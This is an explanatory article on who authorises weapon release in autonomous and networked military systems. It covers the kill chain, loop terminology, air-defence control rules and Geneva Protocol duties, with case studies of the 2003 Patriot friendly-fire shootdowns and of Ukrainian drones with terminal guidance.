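# Human authorisation of weapon release in autonomous and networked military systems

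## What it means to authorise a weapon release

Weapon release is the act that sends a weapon against a target or into a target area, for example when a pilot drops a bomb, a missile crew fires, or a drone operator commits a drone to its final dive. An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to attack until the weapon takes effect. The power to order an engagement belongs to a senior commander rather than to whoever fires the weapon, though the commander can pass it down the chain of command. Soldiers call this power engagement authority, and authorising a weapon release means using it.

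Two changes in military technology have made it harder to say who uses that power, and on what. Some weapons are now partly autonomous, with onboard software that can find a target, and sometimes attack it, after the last human action. Weapons also work in networks, where one machine detects a target, another recommends it for attack and another strikes it. Simple autonomy is decades old. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on such weapons in 2023, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. Those weapons have mostly shot at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to spread autonomous targeting to many more kinds of target and place.

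Campaigners and many states call for "meaningful human control" over each use of force, while the United States calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that varies with the weapon and the mission. Neither phrase specifies what a particular person at a screen decides. Breaking an attack into steps helps to identify those decisions.

### The steps of an attack

The US military divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who said in October 1996 that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

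The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* applies the six steps to dynamic targeting, which means attacks on targets that turn up too late for the day's plan. (In deliberate targeting, planners have time to write the target into the plan.)

*Find* means detecting something that might be a target. Commanders decide beforehand what their sensors should look for and where. An image classifier or a person watching a video feed can do the detecting. The result is only a candidate target, which an analyst or a program puts forward for a closer look.

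*Fix* means identifying the possible target and locating it precisely enough to hit. Analysts point more sensors at it, and software can combine data from several sensors and suggest what the object is.

*Track* means keeping the target in view, a job well suited to a machine. If the track breaks, the team has to go back to the fix step and perhaps to the find step.

In the *Target* step, staff in the air operations centre choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and check the strike against the law of war, the list of places that nobody may strike and the rules of engagement (a commander's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used). Then they obtain approval to engage. Software can match weapons to targets and calculate the damage estimate. The Air Force warns that this step can be the longest, and suggests doing parts of it in parallel with the others.

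*Engage* begins with a last confirmation that the target is hostile. The order then goes to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. The weapon is then released, and onboard software may steer it through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance).

*Assess* means looking at the result of a strike and deciding whether to strike again. Software can compare images taken before and after the strike. A recommendation to strike again starts a new engagement.

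This tidy order rarely survives contact with a real target. If the aircraft that detects the target also carries the weapon, finding and fixing can happen almost at once, and approval and attack may follow without a lengthy process. Even where the steps stay separate, they can go fast. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives the times for an attack in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. Someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., a B-1 bomber changed course for the target at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. there was a crater. Roughly 48 of the 60 minutes passed before the bomber turned, so most of whatever checking took place had to fit in there. (American troops captured Hussein alive eight months later.)

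The six steps also show that selecting a target involves many choices. Sari describes a long narrowing in which commanders, lawyers and analysts discard most candidates by one criterion after another. An autonomous weapon performs only the last part of this process. Its operators define a target profile, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes targets earlier in the process and never fires. A person and a machine may therefore both have selected the same target, and an unqualified statement that "a human selects the targets" can be true even when a machine chooses the particular vehicle to attack.

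### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms classify systems by the person's role in an engagement. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the machine engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine selects and engages targets with no human input or oversight at the time. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, calls this last kind "off-the-loop" and argues that armed forces can permissibly use it in some cases.

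The labels are useful but misleading, partly because speakers seldom say which loop they mean. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes this complaint, and Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) separates an operational loop from a tactical one. In the operational loop, a commander authorises force and sends units on a mission, while in the tactical loop someone controls the individual weapon. For example, a commander authorises force and a pilot launches an air-to-air missile with a smart seeker, but the missile then looks for its target by itself and nobody can overrule it. There is a human in the operational loop, but in the tactical loop there is one only until launch.

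A single weapon can also change category during a fight. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under direct human control. When more missiles arrive than a person can follow, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. This moves the operator from being in the loop to being, at best, on the loop.

Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not describe how well a person supervises a system. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that on-the-loop oversight becomes rubber-stamping when decisions come too fast for people, and when operators fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) criticise systems that nominally keep a person in the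 loop on similar grounds. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, doubts that the mere presence of an authorising human is the central safeguard. These claims concern how people behave under pressure, so how strongly they apply depends on the system and the crew. They do show, however, that a human's approval is not enough to establish that a weapon release was properly supervised.

Horowitz would drop the loop labels and speak of human judgment, exercised by an accountable person before anyone uses the weapon. That removes the ambiguity about loops, but it covers a judgment made hours earlier about a whole mission as well as one made a minute earlier about a single vehicle.

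### What an approval can cover

An approval can cover one target ("that truck"). It can also cover a class of targets ("tanks of this model"), usually within a set area and time window ("inside this box, until four o'clock"). Or it can set only a standing rule about when to fire and leave the decision about each attack to another person or a machine.

Air defence has worked with postures since long before AI, for the plain reason that aircraft and missiles arrive too fast for a commander to rule on each one. In the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, its air and missile defence manual of December 2020, the area air defence commander (the officer in charge of air defence for a whole theatre) or a delegated subordinate declares one of three weapon control statuses for a given area and time:

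- Weapons hold: units may fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order.
- Weapons tight: units may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. This is the normal status.
- Weapons free: units may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

A crew that must leave an unidentified aircraft alone under weapons tight may shoot it down under weapons free. The commander who declares weapons free sets a rule for handling unidentified aircraft without approving any target. The rule is the same for fighter pilots and missile batteries.

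The Army delegates the decision to fire further down when time is short. For Avenger, a short-range missile system, and for the guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells, permission from higher headquarters would come too late, so the decision goes to the lowest level the rules allow. The Army uses "autonomous operations" to describe a firing unit that has lost all contact with its headquarters, whose commander then takes full responsibility under the last orders received. In this usage, "autonomous" describes the soldiers and does not imply that a computer is involved.

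### Five questions

If the labels hide this much, it is better to ask for the particulars of each system and each attack:

1. Who decides?
2. What exactly does that person approve?
3. With what information?
4. In how much time?
5. Can anyone recall the attack?

Who holds the authority to release a weapon affects what information the decision is based on and how long it takes. The U.S. Air Force wants engagement authority to sit with the command post that has the best picture of the situation and can talk directly to the weapon's operators. An operations centre may delegate the authority to an aircrew, with criteria the crew must meet before weapon release. For certain sensitive targets, someone senior to the joint force commander may keep the authority, but referring the decision upward takes time, and dynamic targeting may allow only minutes.

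"Information" also needs to be defined carefully. The Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification for an approaching aircraft: whether it is friend, foe or neutral; what type it is; and, where possible, what it intends. A red symbol on a screen may mark the aircraft as a foe without showing how weak the evidence for that was.

An order to stop an attack may not stop missiles already in flight. In the U.S. Army, a crew given the order "hold fire" stops shooting and, if the equipment allows, prevents missiles in flight from hitting. On "cease fire", the crew stops shooting at the target but lets missiles in flight continue. "Engage hold" stops a Patriot or THAAD missile battery in automatic mode from attacking a specified target, but it also doesn't affect missiles in flight.

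### What a network adds

A pilot who sees a tank, decides to attack it and drops the bomb performs every step of the kill chain. A sensor-to-shooter network divides those steps among people and machines in different places, using data links and software to carry target information from whatever sees a target to whatever can hit it. A radar aircraft may detect the target, software on a distant server may identify it, an officer in an operations centre may approve the attack, and a missile battery out of sight of all of them may fire. The Air Force wants its scattered command posts to exchange target data over links such as Link 16, a common military data link, with enough fidelity to act as a single system.

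This can put a better-informed person in charge of the decision. It also means the approver sees only what the network delivers, which people and programs elsewhere have already sorted and labelled.

The parts of a network may also answer to different commands. An Army air-defence commander is assigned to protect certain places, but may fire only within the authority delegated by the joint air commander, who usually comes from another service. The Army concedes that this split "can appear problematic". It relies on "unity of effort", the principle that both commanders work towards the joint force commander's objectives. To support this, a fire control officer and two assistants work alongside whoever holds engagement authority. They can see the shared air picture and have voice and data links to the air-defence units. The same issue arises on a smaller scale at air bases. Under the U.S. Air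 Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper without the force of doctrine, a base commander with delegated authority can run the base's own short-range defences, but the area air defence commander may assume tactical control of any weapon that can reach targets of concern to the whole theatre.

An enemy can also jam the link. The US Air Force assumes that adversaries will retain this ability, and tells its people to train for missions in which they cannot reach their superiors. *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023), from the Mitchell Institute, a US air power think tank, recommends more F-35 and B-21 aircraft, which can complete the kill chain by themselves when communications fail. For the longer term, it recommends harder-to-defeat kill chains made of many separate systems. Another option is to let the weapon finish the attack alone, as some Ukrainian drones can.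 Jamming stops the attack if approval has to travel over the link, but if the weapon already has approval and only a recall order needs the link, the attack goes ahead and nobody can stop it.

### The legal duties and who bears them

International law governs weapon release mainly through Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), and it does not use terms such as "human in the loop". Articles 48, 51 and 57 of the Protocol contain three duties that matter for every weapon release.

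The principle of distinction, in article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack and using weapons or methods that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective.

The proportionality rule, also in article 51, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

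Article 57 sets out the precautions needed to put these two rules into practice. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. Queguiner notes in his inventory of the precautions for the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the word "feasible" sets their limit. The article also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but it does not say who must do this. *Precautions in attack*, a teaching outline from the International Committee of the Red Cross, likewise lists this duty separately from the "additional obligations" of planners and deciders. The duty is most naturally read as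 applying to anyone who learns of the mistake and can still act, though with some weapons no one is in that position.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Israel and Iran had not. The duty to verify still binds them because, as Sari points out, it is also a rule of customary international law.

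Lawyers disagree about when an operator has done enough to verify a target that a machine will select later. As Sari reads the ICRC's 2026 position, it wants the operator to complete verification before launching the weapon. Sari thinks this is impossible because verification includes identifying the particular person or object under attack, and before activation the target is only a category. On his analysis, the duty to verify cannot be completed until the weapon has found a particular person or object. Proportionality also depends on verification, since nobody can weigh civilian harm against the value of a military target without having established that there is one.

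### One radar, approved in three ways

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar on a hill near a town. The case and its times are invented, but weapons of all three kinds exist.

In one version of an attack on a radar, an officer approves the target by its coordinates, and an operator guides a missile to it by live video. In another, a pilot detects a radar signal, believes it comes from a legitimate target, and fires a missile that flies some distance before switching on its seeker and homing in on a radar. In the third, a commander sends a drone to circle over an area and attack any radar of a given type. The drone, called a loitering munition, destroys itself by hitting its target.

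| | Video-guided missile | Radar-homing missile | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An officer in the operations centre | The pilot, under delegated authority | The commander who orders the launch; the munition picks the radar |
| What exactly does that person approve? | One radar at known coordinates | One suspected radar | Any radar of one type, in a set area, for two hours |
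| With what information? | Recent images, a damage estimate, then live video | The radar's signal and the pilot's briefing | Intelligence about the area and the type of radar |
| In how much time? | An hour, plus the missile's flight | A minute or less | Hours of planning, none at the moment of attack |
| Can anyone recall the attack? | Yes, while the video link holds | No | No, unless it has a link for the purpose |

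The usual labels put a person in the loop for both missiles and out of the loop for the loitering munition. US policy draws the line in the same place and classifies the homing missile as semi-autonomous. But if weapons are grouped by whether a person can recall them after launch, the homing missile belongs with the loitering munition. Horowitz told Schneider in an interview that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that no human supervises the missile after launch.

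The pilot who fired the homing missile had evidence about one particular radar, whereas the commander who launched the munition had evidence only about a type of radar and an area. If a second radar of that type is parked beside a clinic, no person considers whether to attack it. The commander can narrow this gap in knowledge by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time window or a type of radar that only air-defence units use, but has to do so before launch.

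The video-guided missile looks safest on every row of the table, but its advantage over the homing missile in the last row depends on a radio link. If the enemy jams the link halfway through the flight and the missile continues on its own guidance, the operator cannot call it back, just as the pilot cannot call back the homing missile.

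## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and apparently stopped all of them. They also shot down two allied jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. Soldiers were supervising the system both times. British and American investigators later published some of their findings, so the shootdowns are among the better-documented cases of a supervised weapon hitting the wrong target.

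### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches symbols on screens. Each symbol stands for a track, the computer's running record of one object in the air. The computer classifies each track as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the computer bases this classification on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, such as whether it answers an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal. This is a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A missing reply can mean that the aircraft is an enemy or that a friendly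 aircraft's transponder is broken.

The crew is supposed to add information the computer lacks, such as the routes of friendly flights. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode the computer supports the engagement, but the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it, so an incoming missile will get through if the crew does nothing. In automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode an operator can still abort the interceptor in flight.

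Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army fielded it in 1984 the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for semi-automatic engagements, so crews switched to automatic. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war trusting that mode far too much. His main objection to the design is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

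ARI groups Patriot with two ship defences, Phalanx and Aegis, because all three can select and engage targets under defined conditions. They differ in how much airspace they put at risk. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun, reaches about a mile. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in about five seconds, and few friendly aircraft need to fly that close. Aegis, the radar and combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, guides missiles over a far larger area, and its crew can set conditions in advance for automatic engagement. A mistaken engagement by Aegis or Patriot can therefore hit a fighter or an airliner many miles away.

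### The time budget

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar can first detect it 25 kilometres away, roughly where a very low-flying missile comes over the horizon. That leaves about 83 seconds to detect and classify the missile, decide whether to fire, and intercept it.

To estimate how much of the available time a person gets, this example assumes that the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and must meet the missile at least 5 kilometres out, and that detection and classification take 15 seconds. These figures are only illustrative.

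| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first detection to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Time until the missile is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 5 s | 5 s |
| Detection and classification | 15 s | 15 s |
| Left for the decision | 47 s | 2 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the total time to a third, but it cuts the time for deciding to about a twentieth, because the interceptor's flight and the computer's work take as long as before. At 1,000 metres a second, the crew has no time to decide. Radars can detect high-flying ballistic missiles from much further away, which restores some of the time. But the crew has less time for each missile when several arrive together. With five of the slower missiles, 47 seconds becomes about nine seconds each.

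### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. The system sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. It fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

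The British Board of Inquiry found that the Patriot computer gave the Tornado the wrong symbol because its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. The criteria were based on the many types of these missiles in use worldwide, and the descending aircraft met them. The crew had also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence reports that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

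The crew had little other information. Its communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, using the word much as the Army does. Without its own voice and data links, the crew could not see the wider air picture, which would have made it more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

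The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power loss that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler, unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board also counted this as a contributory factor, although an IFF without power might not have responded in Mode 1 either.

US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. It found no negligence by the Patriot crew, which had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the aircraft's route, which planners had drawn up without allowing for the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. The board found that the Tornado had followed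 the published speed and height procedures, although early press reports had placed it outside its cleared zone.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala, in central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what it took for a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes Central Command's finding that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". But two radars of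 the same type can make the same mistake, so the second report was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The links between units spread the error in this case, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had too few links to other units.

The accounts differ on what the command centre ordered next. According to the Washington Post, it ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge there, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. If Hawley is right, the safeguard that commanders had added after the Tornado incident triggered the launch.

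Central Command did not explain how a radar could mistake a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false track and that there was no missile. In his account, the interceptor flew towards the place where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* recounts a precedent from the Gulf War, when electronic noise from American equipment made Patriots fire at phantom targets, as an Army official admitted in 1992. Hawley led the Army's later study of the human side of the shootdowns and had discussed them with the investigators, so his explanation deserves weight, though he gave it in a personal account more than a decade afterwards.

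### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, found three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4, the encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft, "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than the 2003 war.

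Over thirty days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, a system that mislabelled one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile would produce as many false missiles as real ones. Patriot's two fatal errors amount to a lower rate, about one in 20,000 sorties, but they also make up two of its eleven engagements, or 18 per cent. Before trusting a missile symbol, a crew needs to know how often the symbol is right when it appears, rather than how often the system is right overall.

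### Why watching an automatic system is hard

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached Hawley, who had warned the Army in a 1992 working paper that it would run into problems with automatic mode.

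Hawley's answer draws on research into aircraft cockpits and other automated workplaces. Sustained watching is hard mental work, and people do it badly when nothing happens for hours. Operators of a system that works day after day also come to believe that checking it is unnecessary. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice and slower to act, because they have lost track of the situation and must first work out what is happening. Over months they lose the manual skills they would need to take over. Operators of automated systems therefore tend to need more training, while organisations expect them to need less. Hawley says the Army cut the training and experience of its Patriot crews after 1991.

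Hawley describes his account in *Patriot Wars* as a "mostly personal story", not an experiment, and the Army had ignored his warnings. Its main points nonetheless match the independent findings of the British board and the Defense Science Board that crews had learned to trust the system without learning when to doubt it. Hawley concludes that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that such a system is in effect fully automatic when its crew is poorly trained.

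The first official advice after the war was to operate Patriot manually. It came in a briefing by the Army Center for Lessons Learned, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also urged commanders to rely more on procedures, such as safe areas for friendly aircraft, because electronic identification was too unreliable. The British board's reviewer asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

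The Army then added oversight of engagement decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. It now teaches crews to question the computer's classification. Hawley considers admitting that the system can be wrong perhaps the most important change. But in 2017 he found that training was not much longer, that soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as expected.

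### Is a veto enough?

The power to veto a launch, the usual defence of automatic mode, is useful only to someone who is present, knows that the weapon is about to fire and has a reason to doubt the target. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not realise that a launch would follow. In a third incident, Government Executive reported, a crew had left its battery in automatic mode and taken cover, so nobody was at the screen to veto a launch when the radar mistook an American F-16 for an enemy. The F-16 ended up firing on the battery.

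The power to abort a missile in flight did not help either. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors, arguing that the evidence to do so was available after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, and he is probably right, because the director had just seen several units agree that the target was a missile. Central Command announced that it would not discipline anyone.

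Requiring the crew to approve each launch, rather than only letting them veto it, might not have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says the crew considered the symbol for up to a minute before launching the missile. It does not say which mode the battery was in, but with the same symbol, the same training and no link to the wider air picture, the crew would probably have approved the launch in semi-automatic mode too.

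Crews can also make mistakes when their system's data are correct. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack, nonetheless reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain approved the launch about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off. The Patriot crews, by contrast, trusted incorrect output from their system. A human in the loop is a safeguard against that error only with independent information, and against a crew misreading largely correct data only if somebody checks what the crew is telling the captain.

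### Missile defence at human speed

Defenders of automatic fire reply that missile defence is impossible if a person must approve each shot. They are largely right about ballistic missiles and mass attacks, and the critics mostly concede this. Hawley accepts automation against saturation attacks, in which too many missiles arrive for operators to handle, and warns that crews can also fail by trusting the machine too little. US policy exempts supervised defences against saturation attacks from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

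After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless the Air Force controller approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, and Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the order was never tested against one.

The reply is weaker for the Tornado. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* noted, and Patriot's only air-defence task was to protect itself from anti-radiation missiles. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former head of weapons testing, told the paper that if Patriots could not tell planes from missiles, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". A ban on shooting at aircraft would not have been enough, because the crews believed they were shooting at missiles.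 Narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might have been enough, and would not have slowed the crew.

### From missiles to drones

Crews defending against drones today have a different amount of time to decide. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second, first detected at 25 kilometres, takes more than eight minutes to arrive. Under the assumptions in the table above, the crew has over six minutes to decide, so one such drone gives no reason to skip human approval. With a hundred drones, the crew has under four seconds for each. Small drones are harder still, because radars may not detect them until they are very close.

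Destroying a friendly drone by mistake also does less harm than destroying a crewed aircraft, because nobody is aboard. The danger is to slow crewed aircraft, such as helicopters, which a computer could confuse with large drones. This favours automatic fire at small objects close to the defended site and human approval for anything that might carry people. Patriot's all-or-nothing mode did not make this distinction.

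Fast and slow threats can also arrive on the same day, so a crew that has spent hours judging slow targets may suddenly have to judge fast ones. CENTCOM (2026) reported that Iran fired seven ballistic missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain on 5 June 2026, hours after American forces had shot down four of its attack drones.

One night in December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. Its carrier group had just spent several hours fighting off drones and anti-ship cruise missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. Investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness", according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*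 (2025) adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group and that its crew had failed to challenge the error forcefully enough.

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that a legal officer elsewhere in the cruiser's group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as a cruise missile. Soon afterwards a voice on the radio called, "Stop shooting at us." The officer's observation did not reach the people firing in time.

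## Drones that complete an attack without a link: Ukraine and a Swedish test

Israel has fielded the loitering munition Harpy since the 1990s. It can find and attack radar emitters whose locations were unknown at launch, according to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. The crew loads the types of radar signal to look for and sends Harpy to an area, where it circles and dives at the source of a matching signal.

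Harpy's operator therefore approves an area, a period of time and a type of signal, but never a particular radar. This permission is broad, though a radar signal is unusually good evidence of what sent it. Few civilians run an air-defence radar, and its pulses usually differ measurably from those of an airport or weather radar.

Drones in Ukraine mostly look for vehicles and people through cheap cameras, and a blurred image of a truck is much weaker evidence than a radar signal. Most began as weapons flown remotely by a pilot who chose each target. Because of jamming, both armies have moved the last part of the attack, and in a few cases perhaps the choice of target, onto the drone.

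### How jamming breaks the video link

The typical Ukrainian attack drone is a small quadcopter carrying explosives. Ukraine started with off-the-shelf models worth a few hundred dollars each, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The pilot flies by live video from the drone's camera, so these drones are called "first-person view", or FPV, drones. The video and the pilot's commands both travel by radio.

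A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the drone and its pilot use. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer close to the target has a large advantage. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer transmitting at the same power, the noise at the drone is 400 times as strong as the pilot's commands. A powerful jammer can also drown out the video signal at the pilot's end, because the drone sends it from a small battery-powered transmitter. The pilot then sees static, often just as the drone nears its target. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can cut the link once the drone dives below the pilot's line of sight.

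A foreign volunteer named Jajcay, who flew such drones for Ukraine, called them "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming" and came home somewhat disillusioned. The newsletter Trench Art, which retells his account, claims that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem.

### Locking on to a target the pilot has chosen

Terminal guidance usually comes as an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip. *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the modules' navigation function, which includes the last stretch to the target, from automatic target recognition, which helps the pilot spot objects and lock on to them.

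A reporter for WhoWhatWhy watched The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, test its version on an old Lada. The operator locked on to the car and a green marker on the screen turned red. The drone then corrected its own course and dived. Just before impact the operator took control again and aborted to save the car for the next run, which was possible because the operator still had a link. In July 2025 the company announced a ready-to-use module, TFL-1, which makes an FPV drone strike a target the operator has selected, according to *The Fourth Law* from Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

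Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, works in much the same way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the operator designates a target and locks on, and software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack. The software does not classify the object as a tank or a bus, which makes it cheap and robust but unable to detect that the pilot chose the wrong target. If the tracker slips from a tank to a car passing in front of it, such a system would not recognise the car as the wrong kind of object.

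Software that chooses targets has the harder task of searching a scene that nobody has marked, deciding which objects belong to a permitted class, and picking one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists homing and target locking among the narrow, predictable tasks that need little processing power or data, which helps to explain why cheap drones got these functions first.

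The two functions can overlap. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons with last-mile autonomy may carry a library of the targets they are allowed to hit. A drone that has lost its link could use the library to check that the object it is following is still a tank, and break off if not. The same library would also let it look for a different tank. The drone's program determines which of these it does, and an observer on the ground could hardly tell.

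### Hit rates, numbers and prices

The best-known hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government who now works at CSIS. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that in March 2025 she put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 per cent with it. The navigation software takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 metres.

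At the lower rates a unit uses five to ten drones per hit, and at the higher rates one or two. The ranges are so round that they look like estimates from users' experience rather than results from a controlled trial. Better crews may have received the new drones first, or crews may have used them against easier targets, and either would inflate the difference. Even so, the gap is so large that much of it is probably real. The hit rates also do not show how many of the targets were lawful, since hitting the wrong truck still counts as a hit.

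According to Breaking Defense (2025), about 10,000 of the drones Ukraine bought, or 0.5 per cent, had AI guidance. Bondar, an analyst, cautioned that the true total might be much higher. Ukraine had published no target for AI guidance, but she estimated that the military wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. At the midpoints of her hit-rate ranges, that would raise the whole fleet's average from 15 to 45 per cent.

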